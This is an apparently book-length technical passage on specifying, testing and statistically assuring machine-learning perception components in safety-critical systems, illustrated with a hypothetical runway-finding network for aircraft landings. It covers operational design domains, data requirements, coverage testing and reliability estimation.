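Developers usually state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, derive safety requirements from the hazards, turn those into measurable requirements on the learned component, and then derive data requirements from the component requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe these steps in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, as part of a larger method for building a safety case.

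The stated conditions form the *operational design domain*. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides this domain into a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and a set of relations between those parameters. A simplified list for the runway finder might have ten parameters with five values each.

| Condition | Values |
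|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Under 0.5 km, 0.5–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 |
| Height against the normal descent path | Far below, below, on it, above, far above |
| Sideways offset | Far left, left, centred, right, far right |
| Light | High sun, low sun ahead, overcast, dusk, night |
| Visibility | Under 1 km, 1–3, 3–5, 5–10, over 10 |
| Precipitation | None, drizzle, heavy rain, hail, snow |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet, flooded, patchy snow, full snow |
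| Paint | Fresh, faded, rubber-stained, partly missing, absent |
| Edge lights | Off, dim, medium, bright, some failed |
| Surroundings | Grass, forest, city, desert, water |

The relations between parameters are harder to write. For example, heavy snowfall doesn't occur with visibility over 10 kilometres, and which heights are safe depends on the distance. Christensen and colleagues say that some relations, such as those that depend on weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand.

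Suppose the hazard is that the autopilot steers for a point beside the runway or descends too early. A requirement that every corner be within two pixels may be good enough for steering but far too loose for deciding when to descend, because the effect of an error depends on the geometry. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, the near end of a runway 45 metres wide is about 43 pixels across from 3 kilometres away. An error of two pixels to the right in both near corners shifts the runway by about 2 metres, which is probably harmless. If one corner is two pixels too far left and the other two pixels too far right, the runway looks four pixels too wide, and software that judges distance from width puts the aircraft about 250 metres too close. From 1 kilometre away, the same pixel errors put it only about 30 metres too close.

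The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, though each counts as one mistake in a plain accuracy figure.

A requirement on a learned component also needs a tolerable error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, and notes that no current perception system can do this with "probability 1". The tolerable rate depends on what the rest of the system does with each output. In the car studied in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software stops tracking a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Engineers can therefore assess this hazard by counting consecutive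 missed detections.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives such numbers for a sign detector from a numerical safety objective. The results are a hit rate per frame between about 0.82 and 0.91 and a rule that confirms a sign after at least 6 detections and rejects it after at least 7 non-detections. In a window of 12 frames, exactly one of these conditions is always met. If the runway finder used this rule, found the runway in 90 per cent of frames and had independent misses, it would reject a real runway in about one window in 20,000. But misses would not be independent, because consecutive frames look almost the same and a smear on the lens affects them all. If all 12 frames succeeded or failed together, it would reject a real runway in one window in ten. Developers should therefore limit runs of misses as well as the average miss rate.

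Requirements can cover more than accuracy. For a surveillance detector, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) also specifies the form of the output and the processor that the network must run on.

### Bounds, invariances and relations

A partial requirement rules out some wrong answers without defining the right answer for every picture. The most familiar kind is an *error bound*, such as the pixel limit. To check it, someone has to supply the correct answer for every test picture.

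Testers can check an *invariance* without knowing the correct answers. If they darken a picture by a tenth, the reported corners should move by no more than, say, half a pixel. The test takes little effort, but a useless network can still pass because the test doesn't check whether the corners were right to begin with.

Developers can also require a *relation between outputs*. On a normal approach, the near end of the runway should appear lower in the picture and wider than the far end, and the runway should grow from frame to frame as the aircraft descends. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so software can discard any taller detection. The runway check can run during flight, when nobody knows the right answer. It would reject corners scattered across a ploughed field, but it would accept a motorway, which has the same perspective as a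 runway when seen from the air.

### What people can still see

Developers still have to decide how much snow, glare or blur the network should cope with. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human decisions as the standard, so a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either.

They first needed a scale for how much a picture has changed. Theirs runs from 0, for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture, to 1, and rests on a published measure of how much visual information survives. They then altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and showed them to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each. Participants had to choose "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the point *t* on the scale at which people's accuracy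 fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. It was 0.84 for frost but only 0.48 for colour distortion. The requirement on the network is then

*accuracy on pictures changed by at most t ≥ accuracy on the original pictures*

A second version, with its own threshold, compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels.

For the runway finder, pilots would mark the runway's corners in increasingly snowy pictures, and the network would have to find them in as much snow as the pilots could. This gives a regulator a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on how well the developer's network performs. It also covers weather, which stability tests mostly leave out.

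The requirement is weaker than its slogan suggests because it compares the network's performance on changed pictures with its own performance on the originals. In a small worked example, Hu and colleagues show that ResNet50, a standard image classifier, can meet the accuracy requirement with one answer in three correct both before and after the change. Developers would need a separate error bound on the original pictures. The requirement also doesn't cover pictures that people cannot recognise, such as those taken in thick fog, where a confident answer may be the most dangerous of all.

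The pass mark also depends heavily on sample size. Hu and colleagues report that ResNet50 failed the test for added noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, and the rule requires 95 per cent confidence that accuracy did not fall at all. With that much uncertainty, a network would have needed to score about 1 point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass, so a network with no measured fall would also have failed. Failing a network when the test has not established compliance is a sensible default for safety, but it isn't evidence of a defect.

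The thresholds don't apply to other kinds of picture. On a set of much smaller photographs, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A runway developer would have to repeat the experiment with approach pictures and pilots, and give the pilots longer than a fifth of a second. The developer would also have to decide what to measure. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) lists both drivers' error rate and the distance at which they spot an obstacle, and a system could do better than drivers on one measure and worse on the other.

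### From a sentence to test pictures

People who know a task well can often state in words conditions that nobody can define in terms of pixels. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) turns such statements into tests. Each requirement has the form "if … then the component shall …". One requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the component shall not accelerate. The paper deliberately makes the condition narrower than in Virginia's driving law and the demand weaker, so any violation of the requirement also breaks the law.

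The method first labels the training pictures with the terms that the requirements use, such as "within 10 metres". It then fine-tunes a text-to-image generator on only the pictures that satisfy one requirement's condition. The generator produces new pictures, the network under test processes them, and a simple check compares each output with the requirement's "shall" part. For the runway finder, a requirement might be that if snow covers the runway and the edge lights are on, the network shall place the corners between the two rows of lights or report no runway.

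Mozumder and colleagues tested networks that read digits, detected glasses on faces or drove a simulated car against 19 requirements. Classifiers trained to recognise the terms in the requirements labelled 91.9 per cent of the generated pictures as meeting the requirements' conditions. The networks failed tests for 17 of the 19 requirements. Three image classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent of the tests for four further requirements about recognising animals.

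Two of the driving requirements show how much work remains after a test fails. The car often failed to slow for a red or yellow light, but in the failures the researchers inspected, the red light was a long way down the road. The fault was in the requirement's wording, and they suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres". The other requirement was to accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the car had been right not to accelerate. After they removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training set, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that picture also showed a vehicle within 10 metres.

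The reported false-positive rates, all below 11.5 per cent, are shares of all tests, not of failed tests. For the green-light requirement, the rate was 11.3 per cent even though apparently every failure was a false alarm.

The generated pictures also have much the same gaps as the training data. Mozumder and colleagues count it as a success that the generated pictures vary in the same ways as the training pictures. This is useful for testing rare combinations of familiar features, but a team with no pictures of snowy runways can't train the generator on them. It could get snowy pictures from a generator that hasn't been trained on its own data, but in the driving experiments that approach produced pictures with the wrong camera angle and cars facing the wrong way.

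### Whether the data are the specification

Some engineers would say that the data already serve as the specification. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, observe that data determine how a learned component behaves, much as instructions determine how an ordinary program behaves. Hawkins and colleagues note that people in machine learning often regard requirements as implicit in the data. Spanfelner and colleagues make the weaker claim that sample data are a partial specification.

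AVSI objects that examples used as a specification guarantee nothing about the inputs they leave out. Two networks that disagree about a snow-covered runway could both satisfy a specification made of pictures without snow. Salay and colleagues add that a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning procedure, so training can't also serve as verification.

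Labelling mistakes raise another objection to treating the data as the specification. If the data were the specification, a taxiway that an annotator marked as the runway would be a runway by definition. Yet everyone agrees that the label is wrong, and they can say so only because they compare it with an idea of a runway that exists outside the data.

The data is better treated as a design input that needs its own requirements. Salay and colleagues point out that developers can specify what a data set must contain and then verify that it does, using some measure of coverage as a proxy for completeness. This restores part of the traceability from hazard to implementation, but it still doesn't let developers trace from the data to what the network does with a new picture.

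### Gaps, skews and wrong labels

Hawkins and colleagues ask for data requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data match the intended use, so pictures taken from a drone high above the airfield don't belong in the runway set. Defects in completeness, accuracy and balance show up in different ways.

| Defect | Runway example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | No pictures with low sun ahead | Errors cluster in one condition, but only in tests that include it |
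| Unrepresentative data | Mostly large airports with fresh paint | Good test results, worse results in service |
| Random label errors | A few corners marked carelessly | Some "failures" turn out to be correct answers |
| Systematic label errors | Every annotator marks the ploughed strip as the runway | No sign in testing, because the test labels share the mistake |

*Completeness* means that the data include every relevant condition. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of a system's intended function, in which detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because people in the training data moved only at walking speed. A separate test set from the same collection doesn't expose this gap because it lacks skateboarders too.

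*Representativeness* means that the conditions occur in the data about as often as in use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model with very high reported accuracy in detecting acute kidney failure. The patients in its training data were 93.6 per cent male, although hospitals would use it for women as well.

A data set can be representative and still be a poor guide to safety. If one approach in 1,000 involves a snow-covered runway, a representative set of 10,000 pictures contains about ten pictures of snowy runways. A network that fails on all ten can still score 99.9 per cent, and ten pictures may also be too few to train on. Adding a thousand snowy pictures helps with both problems, but the overall score then no longer estimates performance in service. Teams therefore need one data set that matches the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in service, and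 another that over-represents the dangerous conditions.

Removing label errors can take a lot of expert work. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images by Krause and colleagues, in which three retinal specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. Mozumder and colleagues found label errors in a well-known set of face photographs. Their classifier for "wavy hair" reached only 70.8 per cent accuracy, so they examined ten photographs on which the classifiers and the human labels disagreed about "wearing eyeglasses and has wavy hair". The human label was wrong in five of them.

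Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't average them out. The best protection is a written labelling rule. For pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that annotators record the edge of the person's body that is closest to the road. A team labelling runway images would have to decide where the corner of a runway is when snow hides the paint, and whether annotators should guess or leave the picture out.

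### Ten conditions with five values each

Completeness would be easy to show if a team could collect pictures for every combination of conditions. With the ten conditions in the runway table, there are

*5¹⁰ = 9,765,625*

combinations. At two minutes each, one simulator would take 37 years to run them all. A thousand simulators would finish in two weeks, but two more conditions would stretch that to about a year, and nobody could fly more than a sliver of them.

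Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every *pair* of values. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test case covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 cases. The following scheme needs 45 cases.

Split the conditions into two groups of five and number the values 0 to 4. In the first 25 cases, give every condition in the first group the same value *a* and every condition in the second group the same value *b*, and run through all 25 choices of *a* and *b*. This covers every pair that spans the two groups, as well as every pair of equal values within a group. For the unequal pairs, number the conditions in each group from *j* = 0 to 4 and give condition *j* the value

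*(s + t × j) mod 5*

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5, *s* runs from 0 to 4 and *t* from 1 to 4. For any two conditions in a group and any two different values, exactly one choice of *s* and *t* produces that pair. These 20 further cases complete the set. In practice a team would have to rearrange it, because some cases combine things that can't occur together, such as snowfall and excellent visibility.

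Testing only 45 cases saves an enormous amount of work, but it leaves out most combinations of three conditions. Suppose the network fails only when there is full snow, low sun ahead and no edge lights, because it still has enough information when only two of these are present. There are 15,000 such three-value combinations, and 45 cases can include at most 5,400 of them, or 36 per cent. A pairwise set will therefore probably miss any particular three-way failure.

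Pairwise testing also assumes that one test can represent every input with the same listed values. This assumption holds better for hand-written code than for networks. The toy network, for example, made very different errors on two very bright surfaces. No combination of the ten listed conditions can test a condition that nobody listed, such as smoke.

### Shrinking the space before counting

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for test data that cover the whole operational design domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The guidance doesn't settle how to demonstrate that level.

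In this method, engineers merge similar parameters where they can, work out how the others depend on each other, and use those dependencies to exclude combinations that can't occur or don't matter. They then divide each remaining range into bins. Every remaining combination of bins, called a cell, must have at least one test, so a program lists the cells that no test has reached and engineers create new tests to fill them.

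Stefani and colleagues tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs, divided into bins, give 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed combinations that were physically irrelevant. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can't close a gap of 1,000 feet in ten seconds, so that combination needs no test. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

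The 1.97 million records available from earlier simulations reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, and the analysis later excluded more than two-thirds of those as irrelevant. Of the 76,416 relevant cells, the records reached 2,001, or 2.62 per cent. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, but the figures still show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its completeness.

Stefani and colleagues say that the method preserves every safety-relevant combination. This is plausible for the limit based on climb rate, as long as the other aircraft flies level, but less convincing for the rest. By far the largest cut came from dropping two inputs that can influence the advice, and the intruder flies level in the simulations, whereas real aircraft may climb or descend. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, since a faulty network could tell a pilot to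 reverse course and create a conflict. They acknowledge that testing a cell does not show that the system behaves correctly throughout it.

The runway finder would be a harder case because the method doesn't yet handle categories with no natural order, such as grass, forest and city, and much of the difficulty in runway pictures comes from such categories. Distance and height fit the method better, since they divide neatly into bins and are physically related.

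### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Experts normally define the operational design domain before development starts. Christensen and colleagues, who also work at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving it afterwards from records of real or simulated operation. Their method surrounds each recorded point *xᵢ* with a bell-shaped score *αᵢ(x)* that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines the scores as

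*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))*

so a condition scores highly if it lies near at least one recorded point or fairly near several. Conditions that score above a threshold count as inside the domain. Engineers set the threshold with records that they held back, choosing what share of genuine conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

This approach can capture relations that nobody wrote down. An airfield's records might contain fog in calm air and strong crosswinds in clear air, but never fog and strong crosswinds together. Separate limits on fog and wind would allow that combination. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, might allow it too. Christensen and colleagues tested for this kind of error by cutting a region out of their data for VerticalCAS. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of points from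 that region. Their method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when they also gave it examples from the region marked as forbidden.

The drawback is that the resulting domain may be much too small. With thresholds set to exclude a tenth of held-back records, the method recovered 59 per cent of the test points that belonged to the vertical system's domain and 46 per cent of those that belonged to the horizontal system's, because the records did not cover large parts of either domain. Results also become sensitive to the settings when data are sparse. In a five-dimensional trial with a fixed threshold, the overlap between the estimated and true regions was at most 3 per cent of their combined volume with the recommended setting, but reached 59 per cent with another.

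Christensen and colleagues state that the resulting domain reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots at an airfield regularly land in crosswinds that are too strong, the domain will include those crosswinds. An expert therefore has to review the boundary, and the method is more useful for showing experts what they overlooked than for replacing them.

Using the same records to define the domain and to demonstrate coverage of it would also be circular. Every part of the domain would have data nearby because the data defined it. A runway finder trained only on summer data, for example, would have complete coverage of a domain without snow. That is acceptable if the operator stops using it in winter. If the aircraft has to fly all year, the domain has to be defined from the intended operation. The cells for snow will then be empty, and someone will have to collect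 data to fill them.

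## Estimating the failure rate by testing

A team could test its runway finder in every cell of the operational design domain and still not know whether it will fail in one landing in a thousand or one in ten million. The obvious way to estimate the failure rate is to run the finder many times and count the failures.

Even if the program is deterministic, its inputs vary. Ladkin and colleagues point out that its wrong answers occur with the same frequency as the inputs that cause them.

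The testers need to define failure before they can count failures. A corner that is three pixels off in one frame may be harmless, so they might count a landing as a failure only if the reported positions would have taken the aircraft outside a safe corridor. They also have to choose a unit for the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight can make more sense than a rate per hour. For the runway finder, the natural unit is a landing.

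The tests must also match the operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

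Finally, the trials have to be independent, and the system must not change during them. If engineers fix a fault halfway through, the earlier landings tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures seems able to rule this out. Retraining a network and every software update after release raise the same problem.

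### Three divided by the limit

Suppose the runway finder makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of landings. The chance of *n* independent landings without an error is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is the highest rate that anyone would accept, the test should be long enough that a system this bad would rarely get through it. Setting the chance at 5 per cent gives

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

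because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the limit is, for illustration, one dangerous error in ten million landings, the team needs about 30 million landings without a dangerous error. A hundred aircraft making five landings each a day would take 164 years. A thousand simulators, at two minutes a landing, would take six weeks, but they would measure the failure rate on simulated pictures. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure people usually quote for catastrophic failures in airliners, the team would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

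Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system that passes has a failure rate below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

The test also often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A runway finder with a third of the permitted error rate has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30 million landings without an error. Testers can decide in advance to allow one error, but the number of landings required then rises to 4.7/*p*, or 47 million.

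The UK flight-planning system shows that a long record without failure can give little assurance. Before its shutdown in 2023, it had handled 15 million plans without a full shutdown. If those plans were independent trials, the rule gives a failure rate below one in 5 million plans with 95 per cent confidence. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that bound still allows a failure every 20 months on average, so the 2023 shutdown was not very surprising statistically.

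### A thousand frames of one approach

Consecutive camera frames are far from independent, so counting each frame as a trial overstates the amount of evidence. At ten frames a second, a team could gather 30,000 frames from 30 approaches of 100 seconds each. If the network made no errors and every frame were an independent trial, the error rate would be below one in 10,000 frames. If all the frames in an approach tend to succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 trials, which put the rate of failed approaches below about one in ten.

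Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two frames of an approach, *m* frames carry about as much information on the average error rate as

*m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand frames are worth about ten, and no number of further frames from the same approach can raise that above ten. Whole approaches can be correlated too. Thirty landings on one runway in one afternoon share the weather and the state of the paint, so thirty landings at different airports on different days are much better evidence.

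### Why testing runs out before one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

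Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models use the pattern of past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming, generously, that the trend continued perfectly.

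Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so those that remain are rare and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

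Running tests faster than real time partly solves this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach the target in 1.3 years of testing. They dismiss this for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity. Their objection is weaker for the runway finder, because a data centre can process recorded approaches far faster than aircraft can fly them. Testing is then limited by the supply of independent, realistic approaches with known correct answers. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer can take much longer than computing it, which is especially true when people have to mark the corners by hand.

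Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance that it will run for another million is about one in a thousand. An assessor must see 10⁹ failure-free hours before the chance of another 10⁹ reaches one half.

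An assessor who starts with more confidence in the software can claim higher reliability, but little of that claim comes from testing. In one simple case, the median forecast of time to failure after testing is the median forecast before testing plus the failure-free hours observed. In that case, an assessor who observes 1,000 failure-free hours and then gives a median forecast of a million hours must have started with a median forecast of 999,000.

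They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, such as a development method that has always worked. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate and then sees *n* successes in *n* projects should give the next project a probability of success of *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target. Combining a good method with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

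Another option is to have separate teams write several versions and compare their outputs. If two runway-finding networks each failed on 1 per cent of approaches, independently, both would fail together on one approach in 10,000. But some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 2 per cent of approaches are in snow, and each network fails independently on half of those and on no others. Each still fails on 1 per cent of all approaches, but both fail together on one in 200, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent across all approaches. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if failures were independent.

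Aviation software guidance of the time set no numerical error rates, because no method could estimate them with enough confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Learned components depend on testing even more, because they lack much of the usual evidence from reviews and traceability. Even for hand-written code, Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice fell far short of what numerical reliability targets require.

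They also suggested, more practically, designing systems that don't need ultra-reliable software. UK nuclear guidance barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If the rest of the aircraft could catch all but one in a thousand of the runway finder's dangerous errors, the network would need a rate of only 10⁻⁴ to meet the limit of one in ten million. Showing that takes 30,000 landings without a dangerous error, which is feasible, but someone must also show that the rest of the aircraft catches that share of the errors.

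### Starting from evidence already in hand

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than one failure in a hundred million landings. It then uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement.

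Let *L* be the limit, *ε* the lower rate in the assessor's statement and *θ* the confidence in it. In the worst case, the whole of *θ* sits exactly at *ε*, and the rest sits just above *L*, where the system is unacceptable but most likely to pass the test. After *n* clean landings, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]*

With *L* = 10⁻⁷ and *ε* = 10⁻⁸, the result depends heavily on *θ*:

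| Initial confidence *θ* | Clean landings needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32.7 million |
| 80 per cent | 17.3 million |
| 90 per cent | 8.3 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs no fewer landings than the 30 million required by the simple rule, although the comparison is loose because "95 per cent" means different things in the two methods. In the last row, the claim depends entirely on the assessor's initial opinion. The method is still valuable because it shows how much of a claim rests on judgement and how much on landings.

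An assessor might assign some probability to a small hand-written program having no faults. That is hard to defend for a network that interprets pictures because, as Wiesbrock notes, research suggests that testers can always find some input it gets wrong. The initial confidence therefore needs another source, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose building it from the operational profile and stability tests. Some of them had earlier combined prior knowledge with operating data without saying where that knowledge should come from.

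### Weighting results by how often conditions occur

Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate the chance that a classifier gets a random input wrong. In outline, the calculation is

*failure probability = sum over all cells of (share of use in the cell × error rate in the cell)*

Stability tests help estimate error rates because testers can try many small variations of a labelled picture without having to label each one. The tests give the proportion of variations on which the software fails, whereas a proof of stability gives a yes or a no.

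The weights also let a team concentrate on difficult conditions without distorting the total. Suppose the runway team runs 10,000 independent test approaches:

| Condition | Share of landings | Test approaches | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Snow | 1% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The raw failure rate is 47 in 10,000, or 0.47 per cent. Weighted by the share of landings in each type of weather, it is 0.056 per cent. At a northern airport where 20 per cent of landings are in snow and 71 per cent are in clear weather, the same network would fail in 0.43 per cent of landings, almost eight times as often. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and the place where it is used, so an airline that opens a new route needs to recalculate it.

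The shares are hard to obtain. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how often each condition occurs on its own and how the conditions depend on each other, and a program calculates the probability of each combination. This is easier than specifying every combination's probability by hand. The method also shows a weakness in using pairwise testing to measure reliability, because tests chosen to cover pairs of conditions don't reflect how often those pairs occur.

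Ideally, engineers would divide the conditions into cells fine enough that the failure rate was the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice and recommends making the cells as fine as the team can manage. Dong and colleagues say that testing against an operational profile is established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning.

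Weighting makes better use of tests, but a great many are still needed. In the example, 90 per cent of landings are in clear weather. Even if the network were known to be perfect in all other conditions, showing an overall failure rate below one in ten million would take 27 million clear-weather landings without a failure.

### Bounds on error with new pictures

Machine learning has its own theory of how well measured performance carries over to new inputs. A *generalisation bound* is a guarantee that, with high probability, a model's true error rate is at most its measured rate plus some margin.

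The simplest kind uses a held-out test set, meaning pictures that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality says that for *n* independent pictures from the operational profile,

*probability that the measured and true error rates differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)*

For a margin of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01, so

*n = ln 200 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500*

If the runway finder fails on 0.5 per cent of 26,500 such pictures, its true error rate is below 1.5 per cent. The calculation is the same for a network with ten parameters or ten billion, because the network was fixed before the test began. The method is poorly suited to very low error rates, because a margin of 10⁻⁷ would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ pictures, while the failure-free rule needs 3 × 10⁷. Hoeffding's inequality requires more pictures because it allows for any error rate, including those near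 one half, where results vary most from sample to sample.

The guarantee also depends on how the team uses the test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate it unless this is carefully controlled. If a team tests 1,000 networks and picks the one with the best result, that network may have done well by chance. If the team fixed all 1,000 in advance, it can allow for this by dividing the permitted 1 per cent chance of error among them, which raises the requirement to about 61,000 pictures. If the team studied the failures and retrained the network to remove them, this correction no longer works and the team needs new pictures.

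Bounds based on *model complexity* try to do without a held-out set. They start from the error on the training pictures and add a margin for the number of different models that training could have produced. The calculation resembles the one for 1,000 networks, but the number is now enormous. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. For 99 per cent confidence with 100,000 training pictures, the margin is

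*√[(ln 200 + 32,000,000 × ln 2) / 200,000] ≈ 10.5*

The true error rate is therefore at most the training error plus 1,050 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, this bound is correct but useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 111 billion training pictures. Some bounds that use subtler measures of complexity give meaningful figures for particular networks, but such bounds are often still too loose to support a safety claim. An assessor usually learns more from testing on a few tens of thousands of held-out pictures.

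Both kinds of bound assume that the pictures a network receives in service come from the same distribution as those used to calculate the bound. Cima and colleagues say this must be checked before giving any guarantee on unseen data. If the assumption fails, two networks with the same held-out score can behave quite differently.

### What driverless miles can settle

Driverless cars illustrate this arithmetic well, because they crash far more often than airliners and the fleets have now driven a long way. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles they would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the failure-free rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at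 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are *better* takes more miles. The table gives the miles needed to detect a 20 per cent improvement with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance that the test succeeds if the improvement is real.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |
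| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |

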